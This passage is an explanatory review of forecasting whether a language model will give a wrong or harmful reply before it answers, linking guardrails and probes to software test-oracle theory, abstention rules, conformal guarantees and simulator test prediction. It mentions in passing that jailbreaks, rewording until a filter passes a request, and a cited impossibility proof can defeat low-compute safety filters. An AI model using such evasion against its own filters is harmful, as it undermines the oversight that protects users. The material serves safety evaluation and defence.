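# Predicting a language model's failures before it answers, and what software test oracles teach about it

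## What it means to predict a failure before the model runs

Failure prediction for language models means forecasting whether a particular model's answer to a prompt will be wrong or harmful before the model writes it. Software engineers work on a similar problem when they build predictors that use a test's input to forecast whether the test would pass or fail if run. Both fields aim to replace some runs of a system with predictions that take fewer resources.

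*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example prompt "How can I get into my neighbor's Wi-Fi without the password?" One model declines and offers help to a user locked out of their own network. Another begins to list the steps for breaking in. Since the same prompt led to both replies, anyone forecasting the harm needs to know something about the model as well as the prompt. They also need a way to judge whether a reply was harmful once it exists.

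### Test oracles and verdict predictors

Software testers call whatever determines whether a program's output is correct a test oracle. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, divide a test into an input, the program (the system under test), the output and the oracle. Their running example is a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Given 1900, it returns false. To accept that output as correct, the oracle needs a source for the rule that years divisible by 100 are leap years only if they are also divisible by 400.

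Anybody can look up the rule for leap years, but for most programs nobody knows the right output in advance, and working it out by hand takes a lot of work. This is the oracle problem. Testers avoid part of it with checks that don't need a complete answer. They check that the output meets a condition every correct output must meet, or they run two programs that should agree and investigate any differences. Where no such check exists, a person has to look at the output and decide whether it is correct.

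Barr and colleagues define the ground truth as an oracle that always gives the right answer, and add that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, doubt that a single ground truth exists, because one engineer or user may disagree with another about what behaviour is correct. Judgments of harm in chatbot replies support their doubt. When two people labelled the same 1,050 replies for Mishra and colleagues, one marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103.

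Researchers often use another model to judge whether a reply is a failure. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) uses OpenAI's moderation classifier, which scores a text in 13 categories of harm, and takes the highest score as the verdict. It scores the reply rather than the prompt, because a polite reply can still contain instructions for a crime. A predictor trained on these verdicts learns to forecast the classifier's scores, including its mistakes.

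All these oracles check an output that already exists. In Barr and colleagues' formal scheme, a practical test needs at least one stimulus followed by at least one observation, but a verdict predictor has only the stimulus. *Automated Test Oracles for Flaky Cyber-Physical System Simulators* (Jodat, Gaaloul and colleagues, 2025) describes how to learn rules that predict a verdict from the test input alone, for simulated vehicles and networks. One example rule gives the verdict "fail" to any driving test with a road angle above 64 degrees and a speed of at least 100 km/h, before the simulator runs. If no rule covers a test, the verdict is inconclusive and the simulation goes ahead.

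Software testers call this test-oracle prediction. The name can mislead, because the predictor's only information about correct behaviour comes from the verdicts in its training data, which testers obtained by running the system and applying an ordinary oracle. Prediction saves later runs but does not solve the oracle problem.

### Why forecast, and how early

In the simulator work, the oldest reason to predict failures is to save time, since a single test is slow and an unstable one needs several runs. For language models, predictions can reduce running costs. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) used forecasts of success to send each question to a suitable model from a pool. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, this matched the best single model's performance while cutting those costs by up to 70%.

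A guardrail that judges finished replies must either hold the text back until the model has finished or let the user read it before it has been judged. Blocking the request before generation avoids this choice and means that a dangerous reply is never written. But a mistaken block denies the user an answer that would have been safe and useful.

How much a forecast saves depends on what "without running the model" means, and authors use the idea in three senses.

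A separate classifier can predict a failure from the prompt's text alone, without running the target model. This works even for a commercial model whose internals are closed. Running the classifier can still take a lot of compute. Llama Guard 3, one of the guardrails that Mishra and colleagues tested, has 8 billion parameters, as many as one of the models whose replies it screened. The prompt's text also doesn't identify the model that will answer. A classifier can learn one model's weaknesses from that model's past failures, but without that training data, or the model's identity as an extra input, it must give the same forecast for every model.

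A failure can be predicted from the target model's internal activations. The model processes the prompt, and a probe, which is a small classifier, takes the resulting activations as input. Lugoloobi and colleagues take them from the last tokens of the chat template, the fixed markers between the user's message and the reply. Their main probes are linear, little more than a weighted sum. The model must process the prompt anyway to answer, so the forecast adds almost no computation to an answered request. A rejected request still takes one pass over the prompt, and the method needs access to the model's internals. *Context--Answer Metamodels* (2026) lists earlier probes of this kind for the correctness of an answer, the risk of hallucination, and the answer's structure and content.

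Some methods forecast failure shortly after the model starts generating. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lets the model produce one token, then uses the model's hidden states to forecast whether the complete reply will be harmful. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) waits for 48 tokens of reasoning, then forecasts whether the final answer will be correct. Both avoid most of the computation a long reply requires, but a service that streams its text may already have shown some of it to the user.

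Those early tokens also change the kind of evidence available, because a classifier that reads them sees part of the output. In the Wi-Fi example, one reply opens with "I can't help" and the other with "Sure!". It is also hard to keep the answer itself out of view. The 48-token experiment used a detector to exclude replies that had already stated an answer, but 15 of the remaining 412 still gave the answer inside the window, in a format the detector missed.

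Strictly, a pre-generation forecast is made before the model produces any output token, so it can use only the input text and the activations. A forecast from the text alone doesn't require running the model, just as test-oracle prediction doesn't require running the system under test. A forecast from activations requires starting the model and stopping before it produces output. Forecasts from the first output tokens are better described as early detection, which may be more useful in a given product but is an easier task.

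### Harmful prompts, harmful outputs and wrong answers

Prompt harmfulness is whether a prompt asks for something harmful, which is settled before any model responds. Output harmfulness is whether a given model's reply is harmful, so it depends on both the prompt and the model. In the notation of Mishra and colleagues, each prompt has one label for prompt harmfulness, and each pair of prompt and model has its own label for output harmfulness. The Wi-Fi request is a harmful prompt with one safe output and one harmful output.

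A prompt can be more or less harmful than the reply it gets. Wang and colleagues point out that a model trained for safety may refuse a harmful request, while a jailbreak or a subtle rewording can still draw out an unsafe reply. Many guardrails classify only the prompt. An operator who uses their score to predict the output assumes that the model will do whatever the user asks, and the labels for prompts and replies differ often enough to make that a poor assumption.

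Wrong answers are a different kind of failure from harmful ones and need a different oracle. For a mathematics problem, a program extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. Harm has no such key, so someone has to interpret a policy to judge it. The two verdicts can also conflict. Accurate instructions for breaking into a router are correct but harmful, while a wrong sum is usually harmless. A refusal passes the test for harm but fails the test for correctness. Predicting one kind of failure well is therefore only weak evidence that a method can predict the other.

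### Failure as a probability

A language model draws each token at random from a probability distribution, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less likely token. The same prompt can therefore produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. Software testers call this flakiness. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes a flaky test as one that may pass nine times out of ten and then fail for no obvious reason, and advises researchers to assume that all tests are flaky.

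*Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026) separates theoretically flaky tests, which have some chance of passing and some chance of failing on every run, from practically flaky tests, which are seen to pass in some runs and fail in others. Nearly every prompt to a sampling model is probably flaky in theory, so a prediction should estimate how likely the model is to fail.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, 20 times each, across several temperatures and random seeds. A judge model labelled each reply as a refusal, partial help or compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of the prompts changed label at least once. Some changed even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token. Larsen attributes this to rounding in the hardware and noise in the judge. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the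 verdict drawn from many samples 92.5% of the time. A predictor that always matched the many-sample verdict would therefore appear wrong on about one prompt in thirteen if it were tested against only one reply per prompt.

A better target is the failure probability, which is one minus the model's success rate on a question. Lugoloobi and colleagues define the success rate as the expected share of correct answers under a fixed way of sampling. They estimate the success rate by drawing K answers and calculating the fraction that are correct, with K = 5 for their largest model and K = 50 for the smaller ones. The standard error of this estimate is the square root of s(1 − s)/K, where s is the true success rate. For a question the model gets right half the time, the standard error is about 0.22 with five answers and 0.07 with fifty.

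Rare failures take far more runs to detect. In *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025), Kim, Khoramrokh and colleagues ran the test suite of a quantum-computing library 10,000 times for each of 23 releases. The flaky tests they found had a median failure probability of 9 in 10,000. If the runs are independent, a tester needs about 3,300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing such a test fail at least once, and fifty runs would miss the failure about 96% of the time. A prompt with the same chance of a harmful reply would be labeled "safe" in almost any training set, but would produce about 900 harmful replies if sent a million times.

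### How to score a predictor

The test set of Mishra and colleagues holds 6,998 pairs of prompt and reply, of which 3.56% are harmful. That share is the base rate. One of their classifiers, a version of the small text model DeBERTa that they had trained on prompts with replies, saw only the prompts in one test. Its reported precision and recall correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
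|---|---|---|---|
| Reply harmful | 152 | 97 | 249 |
| Reply safe | 175 | 6,574 | 6,749 |
| Total | 327 | 6,671 | 6,998 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, here 152 of 327, or 46%. Recall, or fail recall, is the share of real failures that the predictor flags, here 152 of 249, or 61%. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, here 96.1%, which is slightly lower than the 96.4% that a rule that never flagged anything would score.

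So a predictor can have high accuracy and still miss nearly every failure. In *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction*, Zhao, Tanveer and Zdravkovic (2026) tested SEER, an earlier predictor for tests of program code, on projects outside its training data. It was right 86.72% of the time but caught only 2.95% of the failures. Since 9.1% of the cases were failures, answering "pass" every time would have been right 90.9% of the time without catching any failures.

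Precision and recall both depend on the score at which a predictor starts to flag inputs, but AUROC does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Because it does not depend on the base rate, it is useful for comparing datasets, but it can make a predictor look more useful than it is when failures are rare. Suppose a predictor flags 80% of failures and 10% of successes. If half of all inputs fail, its precision is 89%. At the 3.56% base rate above, precision drops to 23%, and at one failure in a thousand it is below 1%, although the AUROC could be the same in all three cases.

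AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, does show the difference. Random guessing scores about the base rate, which is 0.036 here. Given only the prompt, DeBERTa scored 0.444, while Llama Guard scored 0.052, barely better than guessing. An AUPRC is hard to interpret without the base rate, since 0.444 would be worse than chance on a dataset where half the answers fail.

For practical use, Harman and colleagues prefer to fix precision at a level engineers will tolerate, say 0.8, or one false alarm for every four real catches, and report the recall at that level. They also note that a team can measure precision because somebody investigates each alarm, but can only estimate recall because nobody has a full list of the missed failures. If a predictor blocks the prompts it flags, the team can't measure precision either, because the model never answers those prompts. The operator can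 learn whether the replies would have been harmful only by letting some of the flagged prompts run.

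## When a predictor should decline to decide, and what theory rules out

Measuring a predictor by precision and recall assumes that it either flags each input or lets it through. A predictor can also return an inconclusive verdict, which sends the input on to a real run, a slower check or a person. Software testers used this third verdict long before anyone tried to predict test results, but they applied it to tests they had already run.

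### From an unfinished test to an undecided predictor

ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (1994) is an international standard for checking whether communication products follow the protocols they claim to support. It defines three verdicts. A test passes if the tester sees evidence that the product meets the requirement and nothing invalid happens. It fails if the product breaks the requirement or does anything else invalid. It is inconclusive if the tester can give neither verdict. These definitions predate this edition and appear in ETSI's *Vocabulary of terms used in communication protocols conformance testing* (1993), a glossary from the European telecommunications standards body.

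A test can be inconclusive without any fault in the product. Suppose a tester wants to see how a phone handles a dropped call, but the phone refuses the call, as the protocol allows. Bertrand, Jéron and colleagues (2012), in *Off-line test selection with test purposes for non-deterministic timed automata*, reserve the inconclusive verdict for tests like this, which have found no fault but can no longer reach the behaviour they were meant to check. The tester controls only the inputs, so a product with several permitted responses can give one that prevents the test from reaching that behaviour.

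Engineers who monitor running programs met a similar problem. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007) give the example of a rule that nothing bad may happen before a program calls its initialisation function. If the bad event comes first, the program has broken the rule, whatever it does next. If the initialisation comes first, the program has satisfied the rule for good. Until either happens, the verdict is inconclusive. More generally, the verdict on a finite record of a run is "true" if every possible continuation satisfies the rule, "false" if none does, and "inconclusive" otherwise. Bauer and colleagues argue that using only "true" and "false" would mislead, because an engineer could not tell whether the program had satisfied a rule for good or might still break it.

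For some rules, such as "every request eventually gets an answer", waiting never helps. No finite record can prove this rule, because a later request might go unanswered, or refute it, because a late answer might still arrive.

In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) treat "inconclusive" as the absence of a truth value, which affects how verdicts combine. Before a run begins, "the light will be on at some point" and "the light will be off at some point" are both inconclusive, but it is certain that at least one will hold. If the two claims were unrelated, the claim that at least one will hold would also be inconclusive. An engineer who merges several predictors therefore can't work out the joint verdict just from knowing that each one declined.

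Testers also use the third verdict, inconclusive, when results disagree. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) concerns tests of learned world models, neural networks that simulate an environment. Each test yields four verdicts under different settings. Three or four correct verdicts count as some form of pass, none or one as some form of fail, and a two-two split as inconclusive. A split differs from flakiness because the verdict changes only when the settings do.

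In all these cases, somebody has run the system and still has no verdict. A verdict predictor declines before any run, so running the system can then supply the verdict, as in the simulator tests of Jodat and colleagues. A team can therefore estimate in advance how much extra work declining will create, because that work is the run or review that follows.

### Too little evidence, or a random system

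A predictor may decline because its training data contained nothing like the input, or because the data contained many similar inputs and the system passed on some and failed on others. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of classifiers that may abstain, calls these cases novelty rejection and ambiguity rejection. *Classification with Reject Option* (Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues, 2025) says novelty arises mainly because the inputs have changed since training or because the input is of a rare kind. Ambiguity arises when the same input can have more than one correct label, or when some training labels are wrong. Mistakes by the judge that labels the system's answers can therefore make a consistent system appear to pass and fail at random.

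More training data can reduce a predictor's errors on unfamiliar prompts, but not the errors caused by randomness in the model's replies. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply to a certain prompt 30% of the time. Even a predictor with complete knowledge of the model could only forecast a failure probability of 0.3. If it had to classify a single reply in advance, its best prediction would be "safe", which would be wrong 30% of the time.

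The remedy also depends on what the operator wants to know. A chatbot service can generate one reply, check it and decide whether to show it. That check is enough for this user, even if the next reply to the same prompt would be different. A tester who wants to know how often the prompt fails has to run it many times.

A single probability does not show whether the predictor is uncertain because the model's results vary between runs or because it has too little evidence. A forecast of 0.3 could come from 300 failures in 1,000 runs of the same prompt, or from three failures among ten loosely similar prompts. Further runs of the prompt in question would barely change the first estimate but could move the second close to 0 or 1.

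Language models that act as judges must also distinguish missing evidence from conflicting evidence, and they often fail to decline when they should. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) asked models to check claims against supplied evidence and allowed "conflicting" and "not enough evidence" as verdicts. One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but qualified it for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models returned "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96.

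The panel gave a one-sided verdict on 28 (19%) of the 150 claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. Four newer judges, each working alone, did so on 21% to 48% of them, despite being instructed not to. Nobody has independently checked the "conflicting" labels, so the exact rates are uncertain. The mask example still shows a weakness of relying on confidence, because a rule that referred only low-confidence verdicts would not have referred that one.

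### Chow's rule and the price of each mistake

In a 1957 paper on character recognition, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a classifier should abstain. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule for two classes. Let the penalty be 1 for a wrong verdict and c for a referral, and let p be the probability that the system fails on the input. The expected penalty is then p for a verdict of "pass", 1 − p for a verdict of "fail", and c for a referral. When c is below 0.5, the best choice is "pass" if p is below c, "fail" if p is above 1 − c, and a referral in between. When c is 0.5 or more, a referral is never better than giving the more likely verdict.

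With c at 0.2, the predictor commits only when p is below 0.2 or above 0.8. It only has to determine which side of each threshold p is on, because 0.88 and 0.96, for example, lead to the same verdict.

A guardrail can miss a failure or wrongly block a prompt, and the two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. Suppose a missed failure has a loss of 50, a wrongful block 1 and a referral 0.2. If p is the probability that the model will fail, allowing the prompt has an expected loss of 50p and blocking it has an expected loss of 1 − p. Allowing is better than referral when 50p < 0.2, or p < 0.004, and blocking is better than referral when 1 − p < 0.2, or p > 0.8. Between 0.004 and 0.8, the predictor should return "inconclusive".

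| Failure probability | Cost of allowing | Cost of blocking | Cost of referral | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.2 | Allow |
| 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.2 | Refer |
| 0.30 | 15.00 | 0.70 | 0.2 | Refer |
| 0.90 | 45.00 | 0.10 | 0.2 | Block |

Without referral, the operator would block every prompt with a failure probability above 1/51, or about 0.02. Most of those prompts would have received a safe reply, and with referral the operator doesn't have to block them.

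The lower threshold is hard to meet. A predictor based only on the 3.56% base rate of Mishra and colleagues' test set would refer every prompt. To allow one, it needs evidence that the prompt is about nine times less likely to fail than average. A tester who ran a single prompt repeatedly would need 748 safe replies in a row to be 95% confident that its failure probability is below 0.004. So a predictor has to draw on the results of many similar prompts, and its very low probabilities must be accurate. If it forecasts 0.003 for prompts that actually fail 2% of the time, each one it allows incurs an average loss of 1.00, five times the loss from a referral.

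The calculation also assumes that referral always leads to the right decision. If the reviewer misses one failure in ten, the expected loss from referral is 0.2 + 5p, because a tenth of the failures still get through, with a loss of 50 each. The lower threshold hardly moves, but the upper one drops from 0.8 to about 0.13, so it makes sense to block many prompts that would probably have been harmless.

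### Coverage and selective risk

A predictor that may decline needs two scores, because it can avoid almost any mistake by declining more often. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, define both. Let g(x) be 1 if the predictor decides on input x and 0 if it declines, and let the loss be 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one. Then:

- coverage = the average of g(x) over all inputs;
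- selective risk = the average of loss × g(x), divided by coverage.

Selective risk is the error rate among the inputs on which the predictor decides. To see how it relates to fail recall, suppose that 356 of 10,000 prompts would get a harmful reply.

| Verdict | Prompts | Harmful replies among them |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 7,000 | 14 |
| Block | 100 | 90 |
| Inconclusive | 2,900 | 252 |

The predictor decides on 7,100 prompts, a coverage of 71%, and makes 24 mistakes: 14 missed failures and 10 wrongful blocks. Its selective risk is therefore 0.34%. Its fail recall is only 25%, because it flags 90 of the 356 failures and refers most of the others to the reviewer. At the costs given earlier, the total is 1,290, compared with 2,000 for referring every prompt and 17,800 for allowing them all. Selective risk counts both kinds of mistake equally, but the 14 missed failures cost 700 and the 10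 wrongful blocks cost 10.

Raising the confidence required for a decision lowers coverage, but it lowers selective risk only if the predictor is less confident where it is more often wrong. If its confidence were unrelated to its errors, selective risk would be the same at every level of coverage. Abdaljalil and colleagues tested six language models on scientific claims and medical questions. Accuracy differed little between the models, but withholding the least confident answers reduced the error rate substantially.

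A team that can't assign a penalty to each mistake can set a limit on risk or coverage instead. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes two ways to do this, as alternatives to minimising the total penalty. The team can fix the highest acceptable selective risk and maximise coverage, or fix the lowest acceptable coverage and minimise risk. Some such limit is essential when abstaining carries no penalty, as in Abdaljalil and colleagues' setup, because with no required coverage the safest predictor would never decide anything.

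### A guarantee, and the assumption behind it

A selective risk measured on old data may not hold for new inputs. Conformal prediction turns any predictor's scores into verdicts with a guaranteed error rate. It assumes that the new input is exchangeable with the calibration set, a collection of inputs with known verdicts. Exchangeable means that every ordering of the old and new examples together is equally probable. Independent draws from one unchanging source meet this condition.

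Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe the procedure, which starts from a score for how strange an input looks when paired with a given verdict. It pairs a new prompt with "pass" and then with "fail". For each pairing, it calculates the share of all examples, including the new one, that are at least as strange as the new one. It keeps the verdict if this share is greater than a chosen error level, ε.

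If only one verdict remains, the predictor outputs it. If both remain, the prompt is ambiguous. If neither remains, the prompt is unlike anything in the calibration set under either verdict, which suggests it is novel. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues count both the ambiguous and the novel cases as rejections. Both verdicts also remain when the calibration set is very small. With ε at 0.05 and fewer than 20 examples in total, the procedure can never rule out either verdict.

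The proof ranks examples by a score that measures how strange they are. The procedure makes an error when it discards the new prompt's true verdict. With 99 calibration prompts, one new prompt and ε at 0.05, this happens only if the new prompt, paired with its true verdict, is among the five strangest of the 100 examples. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order is equally probable, the new prompt is equally likely to hold any place in the ranking, so the chance of an error is at most 5 in 100. A poor score gives the operator fewer useful verdicts, but the guarantee still holds as long as the score doesn't depend on the order of the examples.

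Without exchangeability, the new prompt is no longer equally likely to hold each place in the ranking. If users begin to send a new kind of request, and 40% of these requests rank among the five strangest, the error rate for them is 40%. The old calibration data cannot reveal this change. Updating the model can have the same effect, because the same prompts may now receive different verdicts, and so can an attacker who keeps rewording a request until the filter lets it through.

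Even when the assumption holds, ε is not the selective risk. A set with both verdicts is always right and an empty set is always wrong, so the errors among single verdicts are whatever remains of ε after subtracting the empty sets. With an error rate of exactly ε:

selective risk = (ε − share of empty sets) / share of single verdicts.

Suppose ε is 5%, no prediction set is empty, and the predictor commits on 60% of prompts. The selective risk, which is the error rate on those prompts, is then 5/60, or 8.3%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found that earlier papers had used incorrect or inconsistent formulas for this rate. The simple version of the guarantee applies when the operator learns the true verdict after each prediction and adds it to the calibration set. If a guardrail blocks a prompt, the operator never learns the true verdict for it. If the operator calibrates only once, an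 unlucky calibration set can push the error rate above ε, so the guarantee must also include the probability of drawing such a set.

When only 3.56% of replies fail, a predictor that always answers "pass" meets a 5% error limit without catching any failures. The usual solution is to calibrate each verdict separately, comparing the "fail" option only with past failures. The procedure then wrongly rules out "fail" for at most 5% of future failures, provided they are exchangeable with the past ones. This requires at least 19 known failures. If one reply in a thousand fails, a team would have to label about 19,000 replies to find them.

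A simpler guarantee comes from counting mistakes. A team fixes its thresholds, then draws a fresh random sample of prompts on which the predictor decides and checks the verdicts. If the team finds no mistakes in 299 decisions, it can be 95% confident that selective risk is below 1%. This guarantee also holds only for future prompts from the same source as the sample.

### The limits of prediction

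These guarantees allow some errors, and no predictor can be right about every program on every input. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can take any program and its input and always determine correctly whether the program will eventually stop. If such a procedure existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the procedure on its own code and does the opposite of the forecast. It would stop if the forecast was "runs forever" and run forever if the forecast was "stops", so either forecast would be wrong. Henry Rice later extended the result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes, including whether it gives the right output on a particular test.

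The theorem allows a predictor that can decline to answer and is right whenever it does answer. But every such predictor will return "inconclusive" or run forever on some programs. Adding a time limit removes the difficulty, since anyone can find out whether a program stops within a minute by running it for a minute.

A language model with a maximum reply length always stops, like a program with a time limit. With unlimited computing power and an oracle to judge the replies, one could list every possible reply to a prompt and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones. It is unclear whether a predictor can estimate that total well with far less computation than the model itself uses.

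Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under a cryptographic assumption, a prompt filter with much less computation than the model cannot catch every harmful prompt for every possible model. They concede that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but argue that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until somebody exploited them. They cite the theft of over $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

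The theorem is a good reason not to rely on a low-compute filter as the only defence against a skilled attacker, but it does not establish an error rate for ordinary prompts. It is consistent with a filter catching 99% of the harmful requests in a service's normal traffic, or none of them. The proof concerns filters without full access to the model's internals, so it does not directly cover probes. Probes may have an advantage, but they are not guaranteed to work either, because a model can do far more computation while writing a long answer than while reading the prompt.

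Most users are not trying to defeat a filter, and their prompts may contain recognisable signs that the model might fail, such as an unusually long calculation or a request that it has handled badly before. How reliable these signs are depends on the model and its users, and researchers can find out only by comparing forecasts with real verdicts on the model's answers.

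## Predicting simulator test results from inputs

With a simulator, a tester can easily check a prediction against the real verdict by running the test. Jodat and colleagues did this for a network router, an aircraft autopilot and two controllers for self-driving cars. An engineer can read and dispute their predictors, which are short lists of rules about a test's inputs.

### Rules that give a verdict before the run

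Each rule pairs a condition on the inputs with a pass or fail verdict. For example, one rule predicts a pass when a car drives at 20 km/h or less with no other vehicles nearby, and another predicts a fail when the car drives faster than 90 km/h at night in heavy traffic.

Jodat and colleagues call these rules assertions. Programmers normally use that word for a true-or-false expression that checks the values of variables at a particular point in a program, as *GAssert* (2021) describes. An ordinary assertion can reveal an error only while the program runs, whereas these rules need only the planned input.

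The rules in one predictor must be consistent, meaning that no input may satisfy the conditions of two rules with different verdicts. The two driving rules above are consistent because no car travels below 20 km/h and above 90 km/h at once. A rule that predicted a fail for every morning drive above 15 km/h would conflict with the rule for slow cars, because a car driving at 18 km/h on an empty road in the morning would satisfy both.

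Given a consistent set of rules, the predicted verdict is "pass" if the test meets the condition of any pass rule and "fail" if it meets the condition of any fail rule. If no rule applies, the verdict is inconclusive.

Jodat and colleagues illustrate their two main scores with four driving tests. The rules decide three of the four, and running the tests shows that two of those verdicts are right and one is wrong. Then:

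- accuracy = right verdicts / all tests = 2/4, or 50%;
- relative accuracy = right verdicts / tests decided = 2/3, or 67%.

Relative accuracy is one minus selective risk. Accuracy is relative accuracy multiplied by coverage, here 2/3 × 3/4, so it counts an inconclusive verdict as a mistake. If the rules had given an inconclusive verdict on the test they got wrong, accuracy would still be 2/4, but relative accuracy would rise to 2/2. A method can have the highest accuracy because it decides more tests, even if it is wrong more often when it decides.

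### Learning the rules from past tests

To collect training data, Jodat and colleagues generated 100 random inputs for the router and 200 for each of the other systems, spread widely over the possible values. They ran each input on the simulator and recorded whether the test passed.

They then compared several ways of turning these records into rules. Genetic programming searches for conditions by trial and error. It starts with 50 random conditions, which may compare a single input with a number or combine several inputs by arithmetic. It scores every condition against the training tests, makes new ones by swapping parts between high-scoring conditions and altering some at random, and repeats this for 50 generations. It runs separate searches for conditions that explain failures and conditions that explain passes.

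The scores come from methods for finding the faulty line in a program. Those methods treat a line as suspicious if many failing tests and few passing tests execute it. Jodat and colleagues use the same arithmetic but replace "tests that execute the line" with "tests that meet the condition". For the score called Ochiai, the formula is

Ochiai = c_f / √(F × (c_f + c_p))

where F is the number of failing tests in the training set, and c_f and c_p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that meet the condition. The formula equals the square root of precision times recall. A condition scores well only if most of the tests that meet it fail and most of the failing tests meet it.

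Suppose 40 of 200 training tests fail, and the search compares three conditions. The table also gives the conditions' scores under the two other formulas Jodat and colleagues tried, Tarantula and Naish.

| Condition | Failing tests that meet it | Passing tests that meet it | Ochiai | Tarantula | Naish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, sometimes wrong | 30 | 10 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Narrow, never wrong | 10 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
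| Met by every test | 40 | 160 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.01 |

The broad condition has an Ochiai score of 30/√(40 × 40), or 0.75. Ochiai and Naish both rank it first because it covers three quarters of the failures with ten false alarms. Tarantula ranks the narrow condition first because it gives a perfect score to any condition that no passing test meets, even if only one failing test meets it.

Decision trees and decision rules are more conventional methods. A decision tree splits the tests with a series of questions, such as whether the speed is above 60, until most tests in each group have the same verdict. Every input ends up in exactly one group, so the tree's rules cannot conflict. Decision rules are separate if-then statements, which can overlap. Both methods compare only the quantities they are given, so Jodat and colleagues had to supply useful combinations, such as the sum of several data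 flows, as extra inputs.

### Choosing a verdict threshold

Each rule has a confidence, which is its precision on the training tests. If 40 training tests meet the condition of a fail rule and 30 of them fail, the rule's confidence is 0.75. The user sets a verdict threshold and discards every rule with a confidence below it. A threshold of 0.9 would keep the narrow condition in the table and remove the broad one, even though the broad one ranks first by Ochiai.

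A solver then looks for inputs that meet both a pass rule and a fail rule. If it finds any, the procedure removes rules until no conflicts remain. It removes the shortest rules first, since a short condition usually covers more inputs. Among equally short rules, it removes the one with the most conflicts. If there is still a tie, it removes a pass rule, because fail rules tend to be rarer.

Confidence calculated on so few tests can be misleading. If five training tests meet a condition and all five fail, the rule has a confidence of 1.0, but its true precision could be as low as 55% at the usual 95% level. Establishing a precision of at least 90% would take 29 failures out of 29. Genetic programming makes the problem worse because it tries up to 2,500 conditions in one search and tends to select those that happen to fit the training tests.

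A single threshold also treats both kinds of mistake alike. With the error penalties used earlier for a guardrail, Chow's rule would require a pass rule to have 99.6% precision, which 200 training tests are too few to establish.

### Eight subjects and their flaky tests

Jodat and colleagues tested one of the driving controllers in a simulated town against four requirements and treated each requirement as a separate study subject. The other systems brought the total to eight subjects. They ran every training input ten times and called a test flaky unless all ten verdicts agreed.

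| System | What counts as a failure | Time per run | Flaky tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router | Poor quality for people streaming video or calls | 4.5 min | 11% |
| Aircraft autopilot | Not reaching the set altitude in 500 seconds | 0.5 min | 0% |
| Driving controller, town | Leaving the main road | 3 min | 79% |
| Driving controller, town | Getting too close to other vehicles | 3 min | 64% |
| Driving controller, town | Getting too close to fixed objects | 3 min | 70% |
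| Driving controller, town | Not reaching the destination in time | 3 min | 21% |
| Driving controller, single road | Leaving the lane | 1 min | 1.5% |
| Dave2, single road | Leaving the lane | 1 min | 33% |

Dave2 is a neural network that steers from camera images, and the other driving controller is a conventional program supplied with the simulator. Small timing differences between simulator and controller can change the images or sensor readings that the controller receives. The town also adds traffic and traffic lights. The autopilot model has no flaky tests because its development standard forbids random behaviour. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also found that flaky tests were common across two widely used driving simulators and five test setups.

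Flakiness raises the value of a reliable forecast. A single town test takes three minutes, but ten repeats take half an hour.

### How many runs the rules save

On the router, the rules had a relative accuracy of 0.78 and left about 20% of tests inconclusive. Out of 100 tests, they would decide 80, about 62 correctly and 18 incorrectly, and so save the tester 80 simulator runs. That is worthwhile only if saving about four and a half runs matters more than avoiding one wrong verdict. That may be true when a team is choosing which tests to run first, but it is unlikely to be when the team is deciding whether a product is safe.

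Higher thresholds gave fewer but more accurate verdicts. On one driving requirement, the rules decided 24% of the 200 tests in the test set, with no errors. With only about 48 verdicts, the true selective risk could still be as high as 6%. Training also took 200 test runs. At the 24% rate, and if each test runs once, the rules would avoid that many runs only after about 830 later tests.

Coverage varied widely between systems. In the April 2026 version of their paper, Jodat and colleagues report that rules with a confidence of at least 0.9 decided 80% of tests on the single road, but 30% of tests about other vehicles in the town. On the router, such rules decided between 15% and 60% of tests, depending on how the researchers learned the rules.

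The methods differed mainly in how readily they gave a verdict. These averages cover thresholds from 0.5 to 1 and the seven subjects with flaky tests:

| Method | Average accuracy | Average variation in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic programming, Ochiai | 60% | 4% |
| Genetic programming, Naish | 42% | 11% |
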